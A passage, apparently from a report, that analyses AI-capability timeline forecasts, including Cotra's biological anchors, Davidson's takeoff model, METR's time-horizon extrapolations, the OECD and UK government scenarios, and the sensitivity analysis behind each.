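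Cotra then projected when developers could afford each amount of computation. Computing prices would halve every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and after 2025 spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. An 80% interval would therefore start in 2031 and end after 2100. Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date, which seems the most sensible use of estimates that span thirteen orders of magnitude.

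The biggest error was in the growth rate. According to the post on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, whose efficiency rose threefold a year instead of the 30% the model assumed. Effective compute takes almost 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra had said in the report that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

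In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson kept the compute requirement but replaced the single threshold with a gradual one. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on the gap in effective compute between the two levels and on how fast developers cross it. Their progress accelerates as AI takes over part of the research on chips and software. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for full automation and a median of 3.6 years to go from 20% to 100%.

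Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the rest of the economy. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. In Davidson's and Cotra's models, a forecaster can set the growth rate of spending. GATE instead calculates spending by assuming an ideal planner who divides output between consumption and investment to get the most from consumption over time. Real investors have less foresight and different aims, so GATE is better suited to comparing scenarios than to predicting budgets.

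In GATE, developers can also use more computing power to run a model instead of training it more. If a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to run a model replaces a tenfold increase in training, a model trained with 10^30 operations can perform like one trained with 10^31. GATE leaves out the supply of data, and its single measure of algorithmic efficiency does not vary with the size of the training run, although experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that efficiency does.

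### When AI does the research

Davidson's model, GATE and the compute-slowdown paper all use a law of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. E is the research input at that moment, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra input helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

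Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The research input is then E = c × A, where c is the computing power of the chips, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting this into the law makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). What matters is the ratio r = λ/β:

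- If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each takes 93% as long. If the first takes six months, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about seven and a half years.
- If r is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at a constant pace.
- If r is below 1, progress continues but fades. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so the tenth takes about 11 months if the first took six.

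No real system would improve without limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that returns to research fall as software approaches the physical limit on its efficiency, so progress slows again.

The best data on r come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record both the tests they run and the improvement from each change. Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a one-in-eight chance that r is above 1. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were all above 1, but each used only an average growth rate, and none was statistically significant. The evidence does not show whether software progress would speed up or fade, so forecasters have to allow for both.

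Whitfill and colleagues get a different result from the same law because they define E as the computing power available for experiments. Better software does not add chips, so no value of r leads to runaway growth. The truth probably lies between the two cases, since research needs both thinking and experiments. In their version with researchers, labour has a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute has the rest. If AI supplied all the labour while the stock of chips stayed fixed, r would have to exceed 1/0.67, or about 1.5, for progress to accelerate, which is well above their figure of 0.95. But the weight describes human researchers at OpenAI, and AI researchers might learn more from each experiment.

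### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines extrapolation of time horizons with a model of AI research. The group is known for the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model did. The forecast has three stages, which all use the same equations.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The group extends METR's trend and guesses what time horizon such a system would need. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for the help that AI already gives researchers, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The group justifies this last adjustment by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. The horizon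 would then be infinite, which it could never become if its doubling time stayed constant.

An automated coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. The second stage covers this skill, which the group calls research taste. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher" that has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding becomes fully automatic, and long if a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the project.

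In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional. How long this takes depends on the growth law. If research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations using the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. If the doublings don't speed up this way, the project may have to wait for more chips. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years.

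The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Research taste is the weakest point, because the later stages depend on it and nobody has a long record of measurements of it to extrapolate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found the conclusions fairly robust to simplification, but a simpler model with the same main assumptions can also repeat any errors in them.

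### From uncertain inputs to an interval of dates

Models like these have too many uncertain inputs to combine by hand, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. They give each input a probability distribution, draw one value from each, run the model and record the date it gives for the milestone. After thousands of runs, they sort the dates and discard the earliest tenth and the latest tenth to get an 80% interval.

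A model with two inputs can show the effect. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, starting from the same ten-hour horizon in January 2027. The doubling time has an 80% chance of lying between 4 and 12 months. The number of doublings needed has an 80% chance of lying between two (a horizon of one working week) and eight (16 working months). One run of the model might draw a doubling time of 5 months and three doublings, for a total of 15 months. The next might draw 9 months and six doublings, for a total of 54 months.

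If the two inputs are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, the median is 28 months and the 80% interval runs from 11 to 67 months, or from December 2027 to August 2032. Combining the two low ends and the two high ends would give 8 to 96 months, or September 2027 to January 2035. The sampled interval is narrower because few runs draw extreme values for both inputs that push the date the same way. If fast doubling always went with a low requirement, the interval would be 8 to 96 months, and a forecaster who wrongly assumed independence in that case would get a range that is too narrow.

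The milestone never arrives in some runs. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not come this century if it required more computation than the evolution anchor. That case alone accounted for 10% of the probability. Forecasters who drop such runs before sorting the dates produce a forecast that is conditional on the milestone arriving, and they should label it as conditional.

Sampling covers only the uncertainty that the forecaster puts into the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised biological anchors for using single values for the halving time of computing prices and for algorithmic progress. Because Cotra fixed these values, no sample could include the threefold annual gain in efficiency that occurred.

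Forecasters therefore often adjust the result by hand. Lifland's simulations gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. To allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model, Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085. The final 10th percentile is mid-2027, so the 80% interval runs from five years before the median to more than fifty years after it.

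## How scenarios set the upper and lower limits of a forecast

Scenario writers set limits without running a simulation. They describe a few courses that progress could take, explain why each could happen, and treat the slowest and fastest as the limits of what they consider plausible. Officials can test a policy against four or five scenarios more easily than against a probability distribution. However, the slowest and fastest scenarios may not be limits in the sense of a bounded forecast.

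### Four trajectories from one starting point

In February 2026 the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four scenarios for AI progress to 2030: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. For each scenario, the paper describes what AI could do, how it would get there, and the arguments for and against expecting that outcome.

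Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Researchers discovered antibiotics quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s, and more slowly once they had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020, as new methods replaced old ones. So technologies have followed all four courses, but these cases do not show how common each course is, because Hobbs and colleagues chose each one to fit its scenario.

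The numbers come from an annex that extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes on software tasks. The horizon was doubling every seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stays there. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time.

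Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor. Then the number of months needed for n doublings is

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

or simply nT if r is 1. Setting this equal to t months and rearranging gives the number of doublings that fit into a given period:

r^n = 1 − t(1 − r)/T

The period from August 2025 to June 2030 is 58 months. With T = 7 and r = 1.3, the right-hand side is 3.49, so n is ln 3.49 / ln 1.3, or about 4.8. The horizon grows 27-fold, from 26 minutes to almost 12 hours. With r = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.171 and n is 16.7, which multiplies the horizon by about 110,000. The table gives the results for all four scenarios.

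| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by June 2030 | 80% horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 1 | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 4.8 | 12 hours |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 8.3 | 135 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 16.7 | Beyond the one-month cap |

Hobbs and colleagues cap the horizon at 43,830 minutes (one month) because they assume it stops being a useful measure beyond that. The accelerating curve passes the cap in July 2029. Without the cap, it would reach about 47,000 hours by June 2030, or roughly 24 years of one person's work.

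The paper's printed figures for software tasks are for the 50% horizon, and they allow a check. They start from 137 minutes and reach 24 days if progress continues. That is eight doublings, or 56 months, so Hobbs and colleagues appear to have counted two months fewer. On their count the 80% horizon would be 111 hours instead of 135. (The annex also gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.)

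The units cause a larger discrepancy. A month of 43,830 minutes includes nights and weekends, but METR measures horizons in hours of work. The 24 days are therefore about 585 hours of work, or more than three and a half working months, although the scenario describes tasks that take a person roughly a month. That description fits the 80% horizon better, since 135 hours is most of a working month.

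### How much depends on the rate of acceleration

Here too, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period because each takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total time approaches 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months. The accelerating curve becomes infinite in June 2031, a year after the forecast ends. The AI Futures Project expects an infinite horizon eventually, but Hobbs and colleagues avoid the issue by stopping at a horizon of one month.

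They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and try other values. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. They don't state which horizon counts as arrival, but a threshold of about 20 doublings reproduces all three dates. Starting from 26 minutes, that many doublings gives a task that would take one person more than two centuries. The 3% curve would not become infinite until around 2045.

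The slow side of the range is much less sensitive to the assumed rate. If each doubling took 10% longer instead of 30%, the 80% horizon in June 2030 would be 35 hours, and if each took 50% longer, it would be 7 hours. On the fast side, raising the acceleration from 3% to 10% increases the horizon from 290 hours to 47,000. Nobody has measured the acceleration well enough to choose between those two figures, so the annex gives a rough limit for a slowdown but almost none for an acceleration.

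A single curve also doesn't show the large differences between kinds of task. Hobbs and colleagues repeated the calculation for seven of them. In the slow scenario, AI can complete, with 50% reliability, mathematics tasks that take a person 17 days, software tasks that take two days, and tasks on real websites that take about an hour. Moving from the slow scenario to the continuing one raises the software horizon 12-fold, while the gap between mathematics and web navigation within the slow scenario is about 400-fold. A forecaster who wants limits for "AI capability" therefore has to specify the kind of task first.

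To deal with this unevenness, the paper also scores each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. The AI of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them. In the accelerating scenario, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities and 4 on physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Eight variants depart from this pattern. In one of them, "Forgetful AI", progress continues but AI remains poor at learning after its release, which also limits its social skills and problem solving. These scores and variants are hypothetical, but they cover futures in which some abilities improve quickly and others barely improve, which no setting of the doubling time for software tasks can represent.

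### Scenarios built from several uncertainties

The OECD scenarios differ mainly in the speed of progress. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) treats capability as one of five uncertainties, alongside ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. The office developed the scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into these five and defined two extreme outcomes for each in 2030. The extremes for capability were gradual improvement under human oversight and an early general intelligence that sets its own goals.

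Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The office reduced these by morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many variables that nobody can quantify. Analysts list the possible states of each variable, compare every state with every state of the other variables, and discard combinations that contain an implausible or incoherent pair. If they decided, for example, that an early general intelligence could not coexist with low use of AI, they would discard the eight combinations that contain both. Excluding just four of the 40 possible pairs can cut the 32 combinations to 13.

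The office ended up with 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose workshop material but a poor way to find limits, because an extreme and plausible combination can lose the vote for resembling another one. The office also left out any largely favourable future, reasoning that policymakers needed problems to solve, and assumed that the British government would introduce no new policies. The scenarios therefore serve more as exercises for policymakers than as forecasts.

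In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced its earlier scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The new report treats job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and scores each from 1 to 5. It also has five scenarios, but they share three capability trajectories. If progress slows, AI can complete tasks that would take an experienced person days in fields where a computer can check the answer, but it still needs occasional help. If progress continues, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee, including tasks that take a month or longer. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any length of time.

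Two of the scenarios follow the slow trajectory for different reasons. In "Slow Burn", developers run short of computing power and data and reach the limits of current model designs. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains after 2028 and makes computing power scarce. Both have the lowest capability score, although many forecasters would call the conflict in "Open Frontier" a wild card. They differ in almost everything else, including who can use the best models and how much harm criminals do with them. A minister responsible for cybersecurity would need to know which of the two was coming, and could not learn that from a forecast of capability alone.

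The British and OECD sets also have different lower limits. The OECD's is a plateau at about the level of 2025, while the lowest British score still means AI substantially more capable than that of mid-2026. They differ partly because Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, METR's 50% time horizon had reached 12 hours, well above the four or five hours at which progress levels off in the OECD's stall scenario.

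Other groups have chosen their scenarios in a similar way. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible.

### Are the outer scenarios limits?

Neither official set of scenarios is meant to mark the limits of what could happen. The Government Office for Science warns that the ends of its scales are "not absolute minima or maxima". Hobbs and colleagues state that their scenarios do not cover every plausible outcome, and give the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. If the horizon doubled every seven months until December 2027 and then stopped growing, it would end at about 7 hours, between the stalled and slow scenarios, though none of the four curves has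 this shape.

Leaving out a path is therefore less serious than leaving out an end point, at least for someone who only needs to know what AI can do in 2030. The slow curve would badly mislead a planner who also needs to know what AI can do in 2028, because it puts the horizon at less than 5 hours in December 2027 and still rising.

The stalled scenario is a safe lower limit because developers keep the models they have already built. Short of a ban or the loss of those models, the best horizon available in 2030 can hardly be lower than today's. But this limit is of little use to a planner once AI has passed it. The accelerating scenario sets no upper limit on capability, although its measure is capped. Together, the scenarios imply only that the 80% horizon in mid-2030 will be above 52 minutes, a forecast that almost no outcome could prove wrong.

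The paper contains a narrower range, though it does not present the figures as a range. The nine experts interviewed for it, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, expected AI by 2030 to be roughly like that of the slow and continuing scenarios, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of 12 to 135 hours. The outcome could easily fall outside that range. But the experts had little confidence in their expectations, and all of them considered a much wider range plausible, so it would be wrong to treat 12 to 135 hours as their 80% interval.

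The scenarios are more useful as a source of conditions. Wack complained of ranges that came with no reasons for their limits. Hobbs and colleagues do give reasons, saying that progress could slow if training in step-by-step reasoning fails to carry over from mathematics to other work, or if investors see poor returns and stop paying for larger models. A forecaster can use such conditions to set a lower limit, for example by stating that the horizon will reach at least 12 hours by mid-2030 if no doubling takes more than 30% longer than the one before. If the horizon falls short, anyone can check whether the condition was not met or the arithmetic was wrong.

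### The case against giving probabilities

Neither official report gives the likelihood of its scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as out of scope and argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be addressed with more data or probability calculations. Hobbs and colleagues give the more modest reason that the uncertainties make likelihoods difficult to estimate.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, gives the fullest defence of this position. It compares AI forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners may disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, but they prepare for both because both are plausible and would do enormous damage. On this view, a government should ask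 how to prepare for a range of AI futures, and use forecasts to decide which ones to include.

Sarma and colleagues add that nobody knows whose probabilities to trust. Artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, has not arrived, so no forecast of its arrival date has come true. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to questions about events decades away. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, professional forecasters have that skill but lack the technical knowledge, and there is no evidence on how to weigh the two groups' forecasts. In an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which Sarma and colleagues cite, expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from earlier predictions that had failed.

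The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of forecaster. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the survey's date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but slow adoption is a poor explanation for a 69-year gap when the machines would already be better at everything. If forecasts depend this heavily on wording, a probability that looks exact may mean very little.

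Even a correct probability can be useless to a decision-maker. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a new policy would lower it to 10% or 19%. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change if investment or diplomacy changed, and triggers that would make planners revise their assumptions. One of their triggers is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help.

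The OECD curves show how a trigger could work without probabilities. Suppose planners watch for an 80% horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks. The curves reach that horizon in late 2028 if progress accelerates, around the start of 2030 if progress continues, and in 2037 if progress slows. If it came in 2028, planners could stop preparing for the slow trajectory before 2030.

The defence analogy is less convincing when money is short. A contingency plan costs little compared with a war, so planners can afford one for every serious threat. A government cannot retrain half its civil service for a take-off in AI capability while also building its budget around a stall. It has to favour some futures over others, and calling those futures "plausible" lets it do so without defending a probability. No official report includes a scenario for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, even though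 such an event is possible.

A decision often requires only a rough probability. If a programme costs £1 billion and would prevent half of a £100 billion loss, it pays for itself when the chance of the loss is above 2%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 40% disagree, but both should support the programme. If they give no figure, the minister cannot tell whether the chance is above 2%.

### The case for giving them

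Some forecasters do give probabilities, including the AI Futures Project, whose intervals for the automated coder appear above, and several panels and online communities. Sarma and colleagues report on some of these. On Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of the term, so the date is not comparable with those from expert surveys.

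A 37-year shift in a median forecast over six years is embarrassing but informative. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If the median moves earlier year after year, the older forecasts were probably too late, and later forecasters can correct for the error. Scenarios without probabilities don't reveal this kind of error, because sets written in 2020 and 2026 could both range from a stall to a take-off even if the evidence had changed in between.

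Probabilities also show disagreement that a shared list of scenarios can hide, because experts can agree that an event is plausible but differ on how likely it is. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (a mathematical problem with a $1 million prize) by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

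Forecasters can also score such answers afterwards. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who said 81% scores about 0.04 and someone who said 30% scores 0.49. A single score is not enough to show who the better forecaster is, but scores on fifty questions might be. This partly answers the complaint about missing track records, since forecasters can only build a track record by giving probabilities on questions that resolve sooner. However, skill at forecasting two years ahead may not extend to twenty.

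Forecasters would avoid much of the dispute if they stopped assigning probabilities to whole scenarios. "Slow Burn" includes a market correction in 2028, strong public opposition to AI, a narrowing American lead over China and many other details. If it had only six details, each independent and with an even chance of happening, the probability of all six would be under 2%. Every other scenario in the set would be similarly unlikely, and the probabilities would add up to far less than 100%.

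Ranges of a measured quantity do not have this problem. The 80% horizon in mid-2030 will be below 12 hours, between 12 and 135 hours, or above 135 hours, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. The forecaster in the first example was 80% confident that the doubling time is constant and lies between four and twelve months. If the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve, extrapolating from GPT-5 gives the three ranges probabilities of 9%, 40% and 51%.

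This calculation gives the stalled scenario less than one chance in a million, since a stall would need an average doubling time of almost five years. Yet some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed thought a stall plausible. The probability is so low because the forecaster chose a model in which progress cannot stop, not because the forecaster judged a stall to be that unlikely. Comparing the model with the list of scenarios reveals the omission, and a forecaster who takes a stall seriously then has to add it as a separate case with its own probability.

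## How forecasts respond to changes in parameters and in model structure

A forecast can be wrong because its inputs had the wrong values or because its equations had the wrong form. Forecasters have standard tests for the values, called sensitivity analysis. The effect of the equations' form is harder to measure, because forecasters usually have to build a second model to do it.

### Three tests of the inputs

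The simplest test changes one parameter at a time and leaves the others at their central values. Hobbs and colleagues did this for the OECD when they varied the acceleration in their fastest scenario. The test needs few runs and is easy to follow, but it can't show what happens when two parameters are both wrong.

In the earlier two-input model of the automated coder, the time to the milestone is the number of horizon doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time.

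| | 4-month doublings | 7-month doublings | 12-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doublings needed | 8 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Four doublings needed | 16 months | 28 months | 48 months |
| Eight doublings needed | 32 months | 56 months | 96 months |

A forecaster who changes one parameter at a time sees only the middle row and the middle column. Slower doublings add 20 months to the central estimate of 28, and a higher requirement adds 28. Adding both delays to the central estimate gives 76 months for the worst case, but the model gives 96. The other 20 months come from an interaction, because slower doublings add more time when reaching the required horizon takes more of them. Changing one parameter at a time can also miss an effect completely. If chips and power both limit a training run to the same size, adding only one of them changes nothing, so a forecaster who tests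 them separately will conclude that neither matters.

Random sampling changes all the parameters at once, so the result includes their interactions. For this model, this method gave an 80% interval of 11 to 67 months. The interval does not show which parameter made it so wide.

Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the result among the parameters. To find the index for the doubling time, a forecaster fixes it at one value, averages the result over many samples of the other parameter, and then repeats this for other doubling times. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance:

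S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, X_i is the parameter, and E[Y | X_i] is the average result when that parameter is fixed. In the example, the number of doublings accounts for 56% of the variance, the doubling time for 33%, and their interaction for the remaining 11%. Someone with time to research only one of the two parameters should choose the number of doublings.

The indices depend on the ranges the forecaster chose. If a parameter's range is too narrow, its index will be too small. If the forecaster fixed the parameter at a single value, as Cotra did with algorithmic progress, its index will be zero, however much it affects the forecast.

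### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see what drives its results. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, has eight. It estimates when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development, using two equations:

S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f(t) = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E])

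S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of change. C is computing power, and C × S is effective compute. L is human labour, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

The first equation is Jones's law of research with labour and computing power as separate inputs. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. Once AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much. Research speeds up by much less, because labour is raised to the power α, which is about 0.21 at the centre of METR's ranges, and 100^0.21 is about 2.6. The exponent β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, keeping the same growth rate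 takes 8 times as much research input if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times as much if β is 1.

The second equation converts effective compute into automation, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. METR reports this parameter as 1/v. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise the automated fraction from 50% to 73%.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
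| Fraction of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold to 1.25-fold a year by 2058 |

METR calls these values educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. Three of the model's assumptions are deliberately conservative: it leaves out the time horizon, so the horizon's growth can't accelerate; AI never automates every task; and more work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. The model is less cautious in assuming that labour and computing power can replace each other without limit, so that in principle enough chips could make up for any shortage of people. METR defends this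 by arguing that the ratio between the two changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years that matter.

The median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (late 2032 in METR's summary, mid-2032 in a later passage). By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level in most simulations.

To test the model, METR fixed one parameter at a time and took the median date over random samples of all the others. This is close to what a Sobol index measures, and better than leaving the other parameters at their central values. High values of β and 1/v delayed the date most. The other parameters had modest effects. Labour's share was among these because labour and computing power both grow quickly, so progress is fast whichever gets more weight.

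The forecast date for 99% automation depends heavily on the speed of automation, v. To go from 37.5% automation, the middle of METR's range, to 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(5.11/v). That is about 2,100 if 1/v is 1.5, 2 million if it is 2.85, and 2 billion if it is 4.2. If effective compute keeps growing at the January 2026 rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), automation reaches 99% in January 2029, September 2031 or May 2034, respectively.

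In METR's analysis, slow automation moves the median date to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and a β of 0.9 moves it to 2034. METR concludes that dates after 2036 require both at once. Plots that vary one parameter at a time cannot show this interaction. The conclusion also depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters. METR notes that David Rein would start the range for 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5. If the triangular distributions METR samples from are symmetrical, that change raises the chance of a value above 3.6 from 10% to 16%.

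### What later evidence does to the 2032 date

METR doubted that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. More useful evidence came in autumn 2026, when METR finished an 11-week study of research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier.

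In METR's model, a speed-up of this kind equals 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of work that AI has automated, so a factor of 12 means 92%. With 1/v at 2.85, effective compute then has to grow only about 520-fold for the share to reach 99%. If it grows 13-fold a year, that happens in the spring of 2029, compared with September 2031 when the same shortcut is applied to the January figures. Employees may well overrate their own productivity. If the true factor is 6, AI has automated 83% of the work and the date is early 2030. The 2029 and 2030 dates ignore the faster progress that METR measured, which would make both earlier.

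The study also affects estimates of the two parameters that move the date most. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it as strong evidence that gains in capability turn into research labour faster than expected (a higher v), and as weaker evidence that a given research effort yields more progress (a lower β). Both changes should make the date earlier.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that suggest the opposite. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's benchmark trend predicted. If real work is that much messier than benchmark tasks, a given gain in effective compute automates less of it, and v is lower than benchmarks suggest. Naam's figures are a good reason to keep a long tail of later dates. But the Anthropic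 study was of research itself, which is what the model forecasts, so 2032 now looks late for a median. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues go much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### A curve that fixed its own answer

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside *AI 2027*. It forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's trend in the 80% time horizon. It gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

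Like the OECD's accelerating curve, this one becomes infinite after a fixed time, T/(1 − d) months, where T is the first doubling time in months and d is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The model's median for T was 4.5 and its value for d was 0.9, which gives 45 months, or the beginning of 2029. The formula does not include the starting horizon. In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main objections was that a forecast of AI capability should depend on how capable AI is now, and this one hardly did.

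Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 160 hours. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches that horizon in 28 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it would still take just under 45 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change in starting horizon would delay the date by more than 13 years.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that the ease of a doubling depends on what AI can already do rather than on the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond example, because with d at 0.9, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years, and AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

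There is little evidence for the value of d, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months if d is 0.9, after 90 months if d is 0.95, and after less than 23 months if d is 0.8. The original model used 0.9 in every run with an accelerating curve, so random sampling could not show how much the forecast depended on d.

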